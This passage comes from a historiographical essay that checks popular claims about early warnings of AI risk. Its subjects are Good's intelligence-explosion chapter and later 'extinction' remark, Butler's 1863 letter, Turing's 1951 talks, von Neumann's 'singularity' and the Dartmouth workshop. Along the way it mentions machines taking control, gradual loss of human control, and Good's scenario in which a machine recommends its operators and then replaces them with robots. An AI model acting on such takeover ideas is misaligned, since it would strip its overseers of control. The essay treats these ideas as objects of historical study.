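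Most of the chapter is about how a brain stores memories and meanings, and how a machine might do the same with a very large artificial neural network. Danger is a smaller part of it. Good wanted to help people build the machine, and he worried about how much it would cost.

Good based his valuation of such a machine on another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", and Good suggested a million times Keynes's value, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes" (£100 million). Spending that much to gain a megakeynes would be justified if the chance of success were better than one in a billion.

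Good gives his own figure for the chance that would justify the expense. The online copy of the chapter, transcribed in 1999, shows it as "108" with a note to check the superscript. A probability can't exceed 1, so Good presumably wrote 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, which is well above the break-even point.

Good jokes about the sign, but a negative sign would mean that the machine did enormous harm. He mentions "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant", but leaves it out of his calculation. If the machine were as likely to cost the world a megakeynes as to earn it one, the expected gain would be zero, and it would not be worth spending even £100 million. His case for building the machine therefore depends on a gain being clearly more likely than a loss, and he gives little reason to think it is.

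Good's best-known safeguard is the condition he attaches to his claim about "the last invention", that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. The machine would therefore have to be docile before people knew how to control it, and Good does not explain how to make it docile. When he repeats the claim in his conclusions at the end of the chapter, he leaves out the condition.

It is also unclear which "point" Good thought people so seldom made outside science fiction, but he probably meant the intelligence explosion rather than the problem of control. The remark directly follows the condition, so a reader today may well take it as a complaint that nobody was discussing control. Two paragraphs later, however, he complains that B. V. Bowden had overlooked the explosion when he said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man.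 Good thought that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

Selective quotation can make Good look like either an optimist or a pessimist, and both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The chip company Graphcore (2016) quoted the opening line on the eve of his hundredth birthday and concluded that he "fundamentally believed" the machines would benefit humanity. The *International AI Safety Report* lists him among the pioneers concerned about loss of control.

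Someone can hold both views without contradiction. A patient with a fatal disease may ask for an operation they know is dangerous. At least one early reader, Julius Lukasiewicz, saw both sides. He wrote in 1974 that human survival might depend on building the machine early, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant.

### A forecast that failed

The usual story leaves out when Good expected this to happen. He gave several forecasts. The table includes one about hardware, quoted in the IEEE Computer Society biography, and one from the abstract of Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*.

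| When he made it | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | A "really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it happened within a century at all | 1972 to 1988 |
| 1962 | Computers so fast that a million units might be enough to model the cerebral cortex | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | The end of the twentieth century |
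| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | "Within a few decades" |

Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. Good said only that it was more likely than not, so a single miss doesn't prove his probability was unreasonable. The range he gave in 1958 was much narrower, although he called it a guess. He was also wrong to think that mechanical brains would be of little use until they were near the critical size, since many AI systems that fall well short of ultraintelligence are useful.

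His predictions about the design were more accurate. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and to be very good with language. Today's leading AI systems fit this description fairly well, though their artificial neurons don't communicate through tiny radio transmitters, as he thought they might.

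The failed forecast doesn't refute the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is about what would happen if somebody built the machine, whenever that might be. But people who cite Good's chapter as evidence of his foresight should also count the date he got wrong.

Humanity's survival without an ultraintelligent machine also counts against Good's opening claim that survival depended on building one early. If "early" meant within a few decades, humanity should have been in serious trouble by 2000, but people got through the rest of the Cold War without the machine. They may have been lucky, but Good made no allowance for luck in his claim.

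### "Survival" and "extinction"

In 1998 Good received the Computer Pioneer Award from the IEEE Computer Society. According to Barrat, Good submitted a short, playful autobiography in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy.

In the passage Barrat prints, Good quotes the opening line of his 1965 chapter and says those were his words during the Cold War. He "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that line. He thinks people "cannot prevent the machines from taking over" because countries are competing with one another, and he calls people "lemmings".

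This is Good's own testimony, but it has reached the public mainly through Barrat, who is careless with numbers. Besides misdating the IBM work, he gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916 and places him in Hut 18 instead of Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. These mistakes give little reason to doubt that he accurately copied a document he had in front of him. The note's two quotations from the 1965 chapter match the original, but this is only weak confirmation because Barrat also knew the chapter.

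Other records of the award don't settle the matter. Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* reproduces parts of his acceptance speech, which are about chess-playing machines and his 1948 letters to Turing. The IEEE Computer Society's page for the award lists his degrees, jobs and honours. Neither mentions extinction, but Barrat says the autobiography was a separate document, so we wouldn't expect the speech to include it. The best check would be to find the copy of the autobiography Good submitted.

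In March 2005, while Good was still alive, Virginia Tech, where he had taught, reissued the opening pages of the chapter as a three-page technical report. The abstract in its catalogue entry still begins with "The survival of man", which might at first suggest that Good had changed his mind back, or had never changed it.

But the entry describes the pages as reprinted from the 1965 volume, and a reprint normally keeps the original words even when the author no longer agrees with them. The entry doesn't show who decided to reissue the pages or whether Good had any say. The reissue is therefore almost no evidence of what he thought in 2005, though it is good evidence of what he wrote in 1965. Barrat's passage is much better evidence of Good's later opinion, even though it comes from only one copy.

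The claim that Good replaced "survival" with "extinction" is therefore probably right in substance but overstated. In a playful note that he did not publish, he wrote that he suspected the word should change. There is no sign that he revised the chapter.

Barrat goes further and calls the note a "U-turn", but the possibility that machines might end the human race was not new to Good in 1998. He had spoken of extermination in 1958. In 1970, in the paper where he also called for an association to deal with the dangers, he discussed what would follow if people became "redundant and ultimately extinct". Barrat had always grouped Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which is understandable if one considers only the 1965 chapter.

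His opinion of what people could do about it had changed. In 1958 he thought they could give the machines the right aim, and in 1965 he thought they could hope for a docile machine that would explain how to control it. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would defeat any attempt to stop the machines from taking over. When he called people lemmings, he was blaming them rather than the machines, much as Wiener had in 1964 when he spoke of suicide rather than assassination.

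## Checking tone and hearsay: Butler, Turing and von Neumann

Good's note about "extinction" is hard to weigh because he wrote it playfully and because it reached the public mainly through Barrat's copy. Either problem can mislead someone who has every word and date right. An author who jokes may or may not believe what he writes. When a remark survives only in someone else's report, the reporter may have put the speaker's idea into different words.

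The best way to judge how seriously an author meant a joke is to compare it with what he said seriously on the same subject. The reliability of hearsay depends partly on how long afterwards the reporter wrote and whether he claimed to give the exact words. Samuel Butler and Alan Turing are the hard cases for tone, and John von Neumann is the hard case for hearsay.

### Butler's war on the machines

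Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 as a letter to the editor of *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, where he was living. He signed it "Cellarius", a Latinised form of his name. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, recounts that he had published an anonymous dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of Darwin's theory in the same newspaper the year before. Butler undoubtedly wrote the letter. According to *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a reader's letter to *The Press*, he identified it in a 1901 preface as the first part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

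In the letter, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has descended from the lever and is evolving much faster than animals do. People take the place of natural selection, because the machines that serve them best survive. People also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", so over the ages the machines will become the superior race. Butler ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.

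Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, takes all this literally. It files the letter under "existential risk to humanity" and says that Butler recommended giving up machine technology. But the ellipsis in its quotation omits about two pages, in which Butler says that man will be to machines what horses and dogs are to man, and will be "probably better off in his state of domestication". He expects the machines to treat people kindly because they will need people to feed and repair them. Humanity doesn't go extinct in Butler's account, so the label fits only if "existential risk" includes losing control of the future.

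The missing pages also contain most of the jokes. Butler says that our race would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", but that courtship and marriage between machines seem a long way off. He assures readers that eating meat has made animals happier on the whole. At the end, he offers his theory "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society.

Butler's last argument turns an objection into evidence for his case. If people object that they cannot get rid of their machines, he says, this "proves that the mischief is already done". He based this apparent debater's trick on a serious observation, that more people every day were spending their lives tending machines. This is close to what AI safety researchers now call passive loss of control. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the same idea in his later work, where people and machines evolve together, driven by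 the market, because people find it profitable to keep building machines that are better at producing other machines.

Butler's later comments count against one satirical reading of *Erewhon*. Some reviewers thought its chapters on machines were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd, but Butler replied in the preface to the second edition that "nothing could be further from my intention". Gonçalves (2023) still calls the chapters a satire of Darwin's theory in *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's humour. Butler did become a fierce critic of Darwin, but he could have changed his mind after he wrote the chapters.

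The denial doesn't show that Butler was afraid of machines. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), which Gonçalves quotes at length, Butler says he began by asking whether life might be just a very intricate mechanism. If people were only complicated machines, he saw no reason why machines couldn't become complicated enough to count as alive. By this account, he was using machines to think about what living things are, and the call to arms was a comic ending.

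In 1863 Butler did predict the supremacy of machines, as the usual story claims, but the story leaves out his prediction that people would be comfortable under their rule. The claim that he wanted people to give up machines is unsupported. He wrote that they should, but nothing he said later suggests that he meant it.

Later readers could still take the joke seriously. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) reports that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reread *Erewhon* and found its chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic".

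### Turing's two talks

Turing's mother recalled his "particular fondness" for Butler's novel and thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Turing also listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. Butler's influence on Turing is therefore one of the better-documented links in the usual story.

Turing discussed the future of machines in two talks in 1951, and people often confuse them. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* was a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme. Gonçalves dates it only to "c. 1951", and it first appeared in print after Turing's death. Most of it is about how a machine could learn. A schoolmaster would teach it using a typewriter keyboard and two extra keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would look up what it had done in similar situations and how well that had turned out.

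Turing turns to the consequences only in the last paragraph. He asks his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are possible, although he has argued throughout the talk that they are. He expects great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but reassures them that they would have plenty to do keeping up with the machines. He says the machines would not die and could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits", so people should at some stage expect them "to take control, in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*".

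In the original, Turing wrote "had started", as the essay on the problem of control quotes it, so Muehlhauser's "has started" is a slip. The printed editions also differ slightly. In the one Gonçalves quotes, the intellectuals would be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", but the version a philosophy journal printed in 1996 omits this phrase.

Muehlhauser's other change matters more. He ends the quotation at "take control" and drops the reference to *Erewhon*. He wanted to show that these ideas passed from person to person, and the words he cut are direct evidence that this one did. They also clarify "take control", because Butler's machines gain power gradually as people come to depend on them. A reader who sees only the shortened quotation may well imagine a revolt.

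The other talk is *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. It was the second lecture in a series on computers, and Turing's main aim was to defend the view that it is reasonable to call them brains. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, no recording of Turing's voice survives, so we have to judge his tone from the script.

The popular quotation about a "new danger" comes from this talk. The table compares each part of the passage with the short version.

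| Turing's script | Short version |
|---|---|
| If a machine can think, it might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" | Kept |
| Even if people could keep machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power, they should feel "greatly humbled". | Kept |
| A "similar danger and humiliation" threatens people from the pig or the rat. | Cut |
| People have lived with pigs and rats for so long that they have stopped worrying. If it happens at all, they feel, it will take several million years. | Cut |
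| "But this new danger is much closer." | Only "this new" or "this new danger" kept |
| If it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next millennium. | Cut |
| It is "remote but not astronomically remote" | Cut |
| "and is certainly something which can give us anxiety." | Kept, without "and" |

So the short version drops both the joke and the words about how remote the danger is. Stuart Russell used it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book. He marked the main cut with an ellipsis, but the end is garbled as "This new certainly something". People on the other side of the argument use the short version too. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture attacking Nick Bostrom's ideas about superintelligence, gives it without an ellipsis and so attributes to Turing a sentence he never wrote: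 "This new danger is certainly something which can give us anxiety".

Cutting "remote" makes Turing sound more worried than he was. But the cuts also remove his comparison with the pig and the rat, which is funny but necessary to his argument, and the argument would have made him more persuasive. He argued that everyone accepts some other animal might in theory evolve to be cleverer than people, but nobody worries about it because evolution is so slow. Machines could improve much faster, so we don't have the same reason to be unworried about them.

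Russell also says that Turing "did not put much faith" in switching the machine off. Turing's "even if we could" suggests some doubt, but his point is that people would feel humbled even if the switch worked. It was Good who explained, in 1970, how the switch might fail. He thought an ultraintelligent machine could recommend who its operators should be and later replace them with robots.

### Was Turing mocking the fear of machines?

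In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that Turing was making fun of people who feared machines. Newspapers in the 1940s had warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control". In her view, Turing answered this panic with "gentle mockery", though she allows that it had "a serious edge". Her evidence includes his joke about the pig and the rat and his mention of *Erewhon*, which she reads as a satire on opponents of machines.

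A 1948 report by Turing gives this reading some support. In it he discussed people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, and the religious belief that building intelligent machines was irreverent. He called both objections "purely emotional" and said they did not really need refuting. But he was dismissing them as reasons to think such machines were impossible, and he did not say the machines would be harmless.

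On 11 June 1949, *The Times* printed Turing's remark that machines could eventually compete with the human intellect "on equal terms". Almost two years later, in a scripted talk on whether computers can think, he joked that the pig or the rat might supersede us. Proudfoot's account doesn't fit these dates, because it presents the joke as something he "said drily" in reply when the press protested at his remark to *The Times*.

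Her later post for Oxford University Press, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar problem. She writes that Turing cited *Erewhon* to signal that his words were ironic and then "added" the line about the pig and the rat, but the citation and the joke come from separate talks. *Erewhon* was not a reliable signal of irony either. In June 1949 a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, had mentioned it in earnest in a letter to *The Times* urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's work.

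The post also quotes Turing as calling the prospect "remote" but leaves out "not astronomically remote", so its quotation is as selective as the one it opposes. It concludes that nobody needs to plan for a dystopia or a utopia yet, and perhaps nobody ever will. AI has advanced too far since then for that advice to be convincing.

Another of her dates is sound. She says that "a year later" Turing expected a computer to need at least 100 years to pass his test. He said this in a BBC discussion recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast on the 14th, according to the summary of Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* Gonçalves, who criticises Proudfoot's reading, gives the 15th.

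The best reason to take Turing at his word is that he also made the comparison without joking. In the 1948 report he wrote that another animal species might supersede us. He called this prospect "almost as disagreeable" as being superseded by machines, and its theoretical possibility "indisputable". Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. A friend from Cambridge recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", so it is unsafe to dismiss the 1951 passages as "comic-strip stuff", as the Turing scholar Jack Copeland did in 2004.

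But Turing may have been serious without being alarmed. Gonçalves thinks that Turing was attacking intellectuals who overvalued their own superiority, and that he hoped machines would humble them and help spread power more widely. This reading fits the *Heretical Theory* talk, where intellectuals are the target. It fits the BBC talk less well, because there people "as a species" should feel humbled. Gonçalves also has to infer Turing's hope from scattered hints, since he grants that Turing avoided discussing such matters openly.

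In the BBC talk, Turing speaks of danger and anxiety, but the danger is that machines might surpass people, and he says that people should feel humbled even if they stayed in charge. In the *Heretical Theory* talk, he expects machines to take control but never calls this a danger. We get a clear warning about losing control only by combining the talks. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) does this, running three quotations from the two talks together as if Turing had made one statement, and dates them to the time of his 1950 paper. Proudfoot joins the talks in the same way, although she wants to show that Turing was joking.

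It is therefore accurate to say that Turing expected machines to take control, but incomplete without his assumption that somebody would first build machines that think. "Warned" is too strong if it means he wanted people to do something about it. He recommended no precautions in either passage, and he ended his 1950 paper by hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. The claim that he was only mocking the fear is unsupported.

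### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) devoted one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute for a mathematics journal, to a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

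Ulam doesn't say when the conversation took place or put any of it in quotation marks. In the sentence just before, he does put quotation marks around von Neumann's remark that people may lose interest in science. He evidently used them for exact words, so the word "singularity" could have been Ulam's or von Neumann's.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. Both men would have used the term often. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of predicting events from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam's own use of the language of functions to discuss history makes it a little more likely that "singularity" was his word rather than von Neumann's.

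Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) shows that Ulam sent a draft of the tribute to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957 and said he had written it "in haste". Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word". Ulam later changed quite a few words but left the sentence about the singularity alone, so it probably says what he wanted it to say, though nobody else has confirmed the conversation.

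Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that did most to attach the word "singularity" to superhuman AI, Vernor Vinge says that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann and warns that von Neumann seems to have had "normal progress" in mind instead of superhuman intellect. But Vinge also says that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which nobody can know from a paraphrase.

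Von Neumann's lectures are much better evidence of what he thought about machines. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948, he considered machines that build other machines. He thought simple ones could only build machines less complicated than themselves, but that above a minimum level of complication, machines could copy themselves "or even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he called this threshold a "critical size". He said that above this size, the process could become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each machine building others more complex than itself.

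This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but von Neumann was describing growth in complexity, and a more complex machine isn't necessarily more intelligent. In the passages that Muehlhauser quotes, he doesn't say that the growth would be fast or that it would leave people behind. A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline suggests that the 1948 lecture may contain the first explicit discussion of machines creating machines "more intelligent than themselves", but in the passage in the timeline, von Neumann discusses only complication.

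Good also used the phrase "critical size" in his 1958 lecture, but he may not have taken it from von Neumann, whose Illinois lectures were not printed until 1966. Both men could easily have borrowed it from nuclear physics, where a piece of uranium has to reach a critical size before it can sustain a chain reaction. Good could have read von Neumann's 1948 lecture, which was in print by 1951, but that doesn't show he did.

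In his lectures, von Neumann anticipated the idea of an intelligence explosion. The claim that he was the first to speak of a technological "singularity" is unsupported, because the word may have been Ulam's. There is also no evidence that von Neumann was thinking of superhuman AI in his conversation with Ulam. People who want to cite him on self-improving machines would do better to quote the lectures, although the passages they usually choose contain no warning.

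## Checking an event: the Dartmouth workshop of 1956

In the usual story, a small group of scientists founded artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 and took no notice of the danger. About twenty people came, and some of them later remembered the summer differently. The best place to start checking is with papers from 1955 and 1956, written before anyone knew the workshop would become famous. Later recollections come next, and plaques and anniversary articles come last because they mainly show how people want to remember the event.

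The most important paper is *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a "2 month, 10 man study". The four applicants were John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the proposal in 2006, it left out their individual research plans, which are the best evidence of what each man expected.

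The fullest record of the summer comes from Ray Solomonoff, a researcher from New York who took notes throughout. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by his wife, Grace Solomonoff, draws on his notes, those of another participant, Trenchard More, and letters from the Rockefeller Foundation's files. The historian Ronald Kline also used unpublished archives for *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011).

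### What the organisers expected from one summer

The organisers thought that a well-chosen group of scientists, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems they listed. These were how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. A significant advance on one of these would have met the forecast, so it was more modest than people suggest when they say, as they often do, that the organisers expected to solve intelligence in a single summer.

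In the proposal's most sweeping sentence, the organisers planned to work from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* says they hoped "to prove" this, which turns their starting assumption into the summer's goal.

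The individual plans were more modest. Rochester, who wanted machines to show originality, thought two approaches would probably succeed eventually, but he couldn't tell "how many years or generations it would take". Shannon wanted to start with very simple environments and wasn't sure he could stay for the whole two months. Minsky's plan sounds most like a deadline. He hoped to have a model of a learning machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer" by summer 1956. The machine would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out actions in that model first.

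In an anniversary article for the Dartmouth alumni magazine, Hertog (2026) attributes Minsky's sentence to McCarthy and presents it as a forecast about a machine that could imitate the human mind. Minsky was describing how far he hoped his own project would get by the time the workshop began.

McCarthy may have hoped for more than he put in writing. Hertog quotes Ray Solomonoff, who recalled in 2006 that McCarthy thought the group would "get something really going by the end of the conference". That is still much less than solving intelligence, so the claim is false about what the organisers wrote, and the evidence doesn't show that they privately believed it.

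The Dartmouth proposal was too optimistic about computers, though. It said that existing machines might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the "major obstacle" was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. Today's AI systems need far more computing power than anyone had in 1955.

### Money, length and attendance

The organisers asked for $13,500, although the items in their budget add up to $13,000. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter of 30 November 1955, he called this "a modest gamble" on a field "still difficult to grasp very clearly".

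Later writers have given other figures. Among them are McCarthy himself, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), and the student newspaper The Dartmouth (2023).

| Account | Sum requested | Sum granted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | $13,500 | | Two months (planned) |
| Morison's letter, 1955 | | $7,500 | Five weeks (offered) |
| Ray Solomonoff's notes, 1956 | | | "Roughly eight weeks" |
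| McCarthy, 1987 | $15,000 | $7,500 | |
| Rockefeller Archive Center | $13,500 | $7,500 | Five weeks |
| The Dartmouth, 2023 | | | Six weeks |
| Hertog, 2026 | $14,000 | Half | Eight weeks |

The foundation gave a little over half of what the organisers wanted, so the claim that it fully funded the workshop is false. McCarthy was inconsistent about how much the shortfall mattered. In 1987 he doubted that they had spent all of the $7,500 and blamed the timing, because the money came in December, when most people already had summer plans. In a 2011 interview that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he said the foundation hadn't given "anywhere near enough" for everyone to stay all summer. He mentioned people's other commitments both times, so that part of his explanation is more reliable. The project's accounts, if they survive, would show whether any money was left over.

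The Archive Center's figure of "five weeks" probably comes from Morison's offer. Ray Solomonoff's notes date the workshop to between about 18 June and 17 August, and Grace Solomonoff reports that Minsky and More's notes agree, so "two months" is about right.

The phrase "ten or eleven men" describes the plan for the workshop. In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison eleven names. Six were to stay for the whole period, three for four weeks and two for two weeks. Two of the six never came. Grace Solomonoff says that only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, but Minsky is missing from More's attendance record for the week of 16 July, when four people attended the sessions. On other days between three and about eight attended.

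Several lists of names exist, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Ray Solomonoff listed 20 people who came. More's list has 32 names, including Norbert Wiener's, but More ranked people by a mixture of attendance, interest, centrality and "suggested attendance", so being on it doesn't prove that someone attended. McCarthy lost his own list, and the one he sent out afterwards was a mailing list of 47 people interested in the subject. It omits Arthur Samuel, who had spoken about his checkers program on 6 August.

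The participants also did not work on one project. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy was still asking whether the others would like to work on chess. Ray Solomonoff noted that Minsky was "very much against" it and that Rochester would go along "if there is nothing better". Nothing came of the idea, and McCarthy later wrote that "there was no real joint work". The claim that ten or eleven men worked together for two months is therefore false, although the workshop did last two months.

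### Who named the field, and why

*The Dartmouth* reported that scientists coined the term "artificial intelligence" at the meeting. The college's *Where AI was Born* makes the same claim, saying that people "coined, debated, and defined" the term in classrooms and corridors. But the term is in the title of the workshop proposal, which the organisers dated 31 August 1955, almost ten months before anyone arrived.

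McCarthy may not have coined the term "artificial intelligence" in Hanover, where the workshop was held. He recalled taking up AI full time during a summer job at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, apparently in 1955. He also vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the term before, though nobody had found an earlier example. The Archive Center's wording, "first known use", is accurate for the proposal. A plaque that Dartmouth put up in 2006 misdates the "first use" by crediting it to the workshop.

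"Defined" has better support. McCarthy's mailing list describes the artificial intelligence problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. Grace Solomonoff quotes this definition as part of the 1955 proposal, though she notes that it isn't in Ray's copy. But McCarthy must have written the list in 1956 or later, because it mentions people who had taken part in the workshop. The mistake is understandable, since at least one copy of the proposal has the list attached at the end.

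Many people now say that McCarthy chose the name partly to distance himself from Wiener. Grace Solomonoff repeats this in her later biography of Ray, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). In her account, McCarthy thought cybernetics was too concerned with analog feedback, didn't want to accept Wiener as a "guru" or argue with him, and wanted to avoid the narrower field of automata theory, the mathematical study of abstract machines. She takes these reasons from Nils Nilsson's 2010 history of AI and quotes no letter from 1955 that mentions them.

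In 1987 McCarthy explained the name without mentioning Wiener. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, and Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers "pedestrian", so for the summer project he wanted a name that would "nail the flag to the mast".

Both explanations could be true. McCarthy left Wiener off the list of eleven and the mailing list, which fits the first explanation. But Warren McCulloch and Ross Ashby, two prominent figures in cybernetics, came to Dartmouth, and Ashby spoke about his homeostat, an electromechanical device that searched for a stable state whenever something disturbed it. If McCarthy was avoiding Wiener, he was more anxious to avoid Wiener himself and the word "cybernetics" than the whole subject.

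The claim about Wiener is plausible if people keep the word "partly" and treat the claim as an explanation given long after the event. It is weak evidence that the founders ignored the danger, because McCarthy's reported objections were to analog feedback and Wiener's assertiveness, which are unrelated to Wiener's warnings.

### Did the workshop found the field?

McCarthy himself had reservations about this. He wrote that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had begun the first continuous work on AI in 1954, and that in 1956 only their team and Samuel had results from working programs. "Minsky and I had theories," he added. People already working on AI mostly carried on as before, and the others did not take it up.

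McCarthy thought the workshop mattered because it gave the subject a name and drew attention to it. When he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, they met enthusiasm instead of "a blank stare".

Ray Solomonoff was less impressed at the time. He wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive", and that one benefit had been learning "how poor most thought in this field is". Grace Solomonoff quotes the phrase "a piece of AI mythology" from Kline's article to illustrate the view that the event's importance is largely legend.

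In 1987 McCarthy could name only a few scientific results from the workshop, including a geometry program and some of the ideas behind his programming language Lisp, and wondered whether there had been others. Grace Solomonoff found two more. In 2010 Minsky wrote that Ray's early ideas about machines that learn by manipulating symbols had "completely replaced" his own approach of training neural networks. Ray credited a remark of McCarthy's with helping him towards his later theory of probability. Grace Solomonoff is hardly a neutral judge of Ray's importance, and these are memories from decades later. But both men were crediting someone else, which makes their testimony more believable.

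So the claim that the workshop founded AI is accurate but incomplete. The workshop gave the field a name and introduced some of its leaders to one another's work, but the research had already begun.

### Self-improvement and danger in the records

Self-improvement is the fifth of seven topics in the proposal and gets three sentences. The organisers thought a truly intelligent machine would probably do things "which may best be described as self-improvement". They added that some schemes for this deserved further study, and that people could probably study the question abstractly too. They didn't discuss how fast a machine might improve or whether it would ever stop, and they may have meant only a program that learns from practice.

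At the workshop McCarthy went a little further. Hertog quotes More's note from the fifth week that McCarthy was increasingly interested in "writing a program that will write programs". This idea is close to one part of I. J. Good's argument and came two years before Good's lecture at IBM. But there is no sign that McCarthy concluded, as Good did, that an explosion would follow.

The proposal does not discuss danger. Rochester's research plan uses the word "control" to mean the mechanism that directs the operations of a computer or a brain. Rochester also considers a computer that occasionally carries out a random number as an instruction. He expects "chaos" until the machine tries "something forbidden" or stops, so the only harm in his example is that the experiment ends.

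The notes that Grace Solomonoff quotes cover learning, search, logic and games, and don't mention danger or loss of control either. How much this omission proves depends on whether anyone would have written down such a discussion and whether the page would have survived.

People asking a foundation for money have little reason to mention that their project might be dangerous, so the lack of a warning in the proposal is weak evidence about what its authors thought. The notes are better evidence, but they cover only part of the summer. *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of some of Ray Solomonoff's papers, lists his notes on seven days of talks and More's report on the fifth and sixth weeks. Together these cover 15 of the 45 weekdays from 18 June to 17 August. Other notebooks exist, but the catalogue also has gaps. For example, it has only the first page of a paper by Minsky. In his mailing list,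 McCarthy promised a report on the summer, but he later recalled that there never was one. The participants also talked over tea and on the golf course, where they probably took few notes.

A planned session on the dangers of AI would probably have left some trace in the proposal or the letters, so it is reasonable to conclude that the topic was not on the agenda. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that nobody at Dartmouth had thought about the dangers.

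There is even some evidence against it. Grace Solomonoff writes in the biography that Ray, while a student at the University of Chicago, called for a conference of scientists on the "possibilities and dangers of cybernetics", but nobody responded. She doesn't quote a document, and she gets at least one fact about these years wrong, naming the Ford Foundation as the workshop's funder. If a copy of Ray's appeal turns up, it will show that one of the three people who stayed all summer had worried about the dangers years earlier.

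Such a find would also make it more significant that Ray's notes don't mention a discussion of danger. Minsky had recommended inviting him because he "incessantly fills notebooks" with his own and other people's ideas. If somebody had led such a discussion, a constant note-taker who was worried about danger would probably have recorded it.

### How common was early overoptimism?

The belief that the organisers expected success in one summer may come partly from AI researchers' later predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed many of these for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was considering the risks of advanced AI. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might be only a couple of decades away. Minsky, for example, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence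 would be substantially solved "within a generation".

Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate some of the best-known examples. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the reporter, Brad Darrach, of inventing things. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", so his quotations are unreliable.

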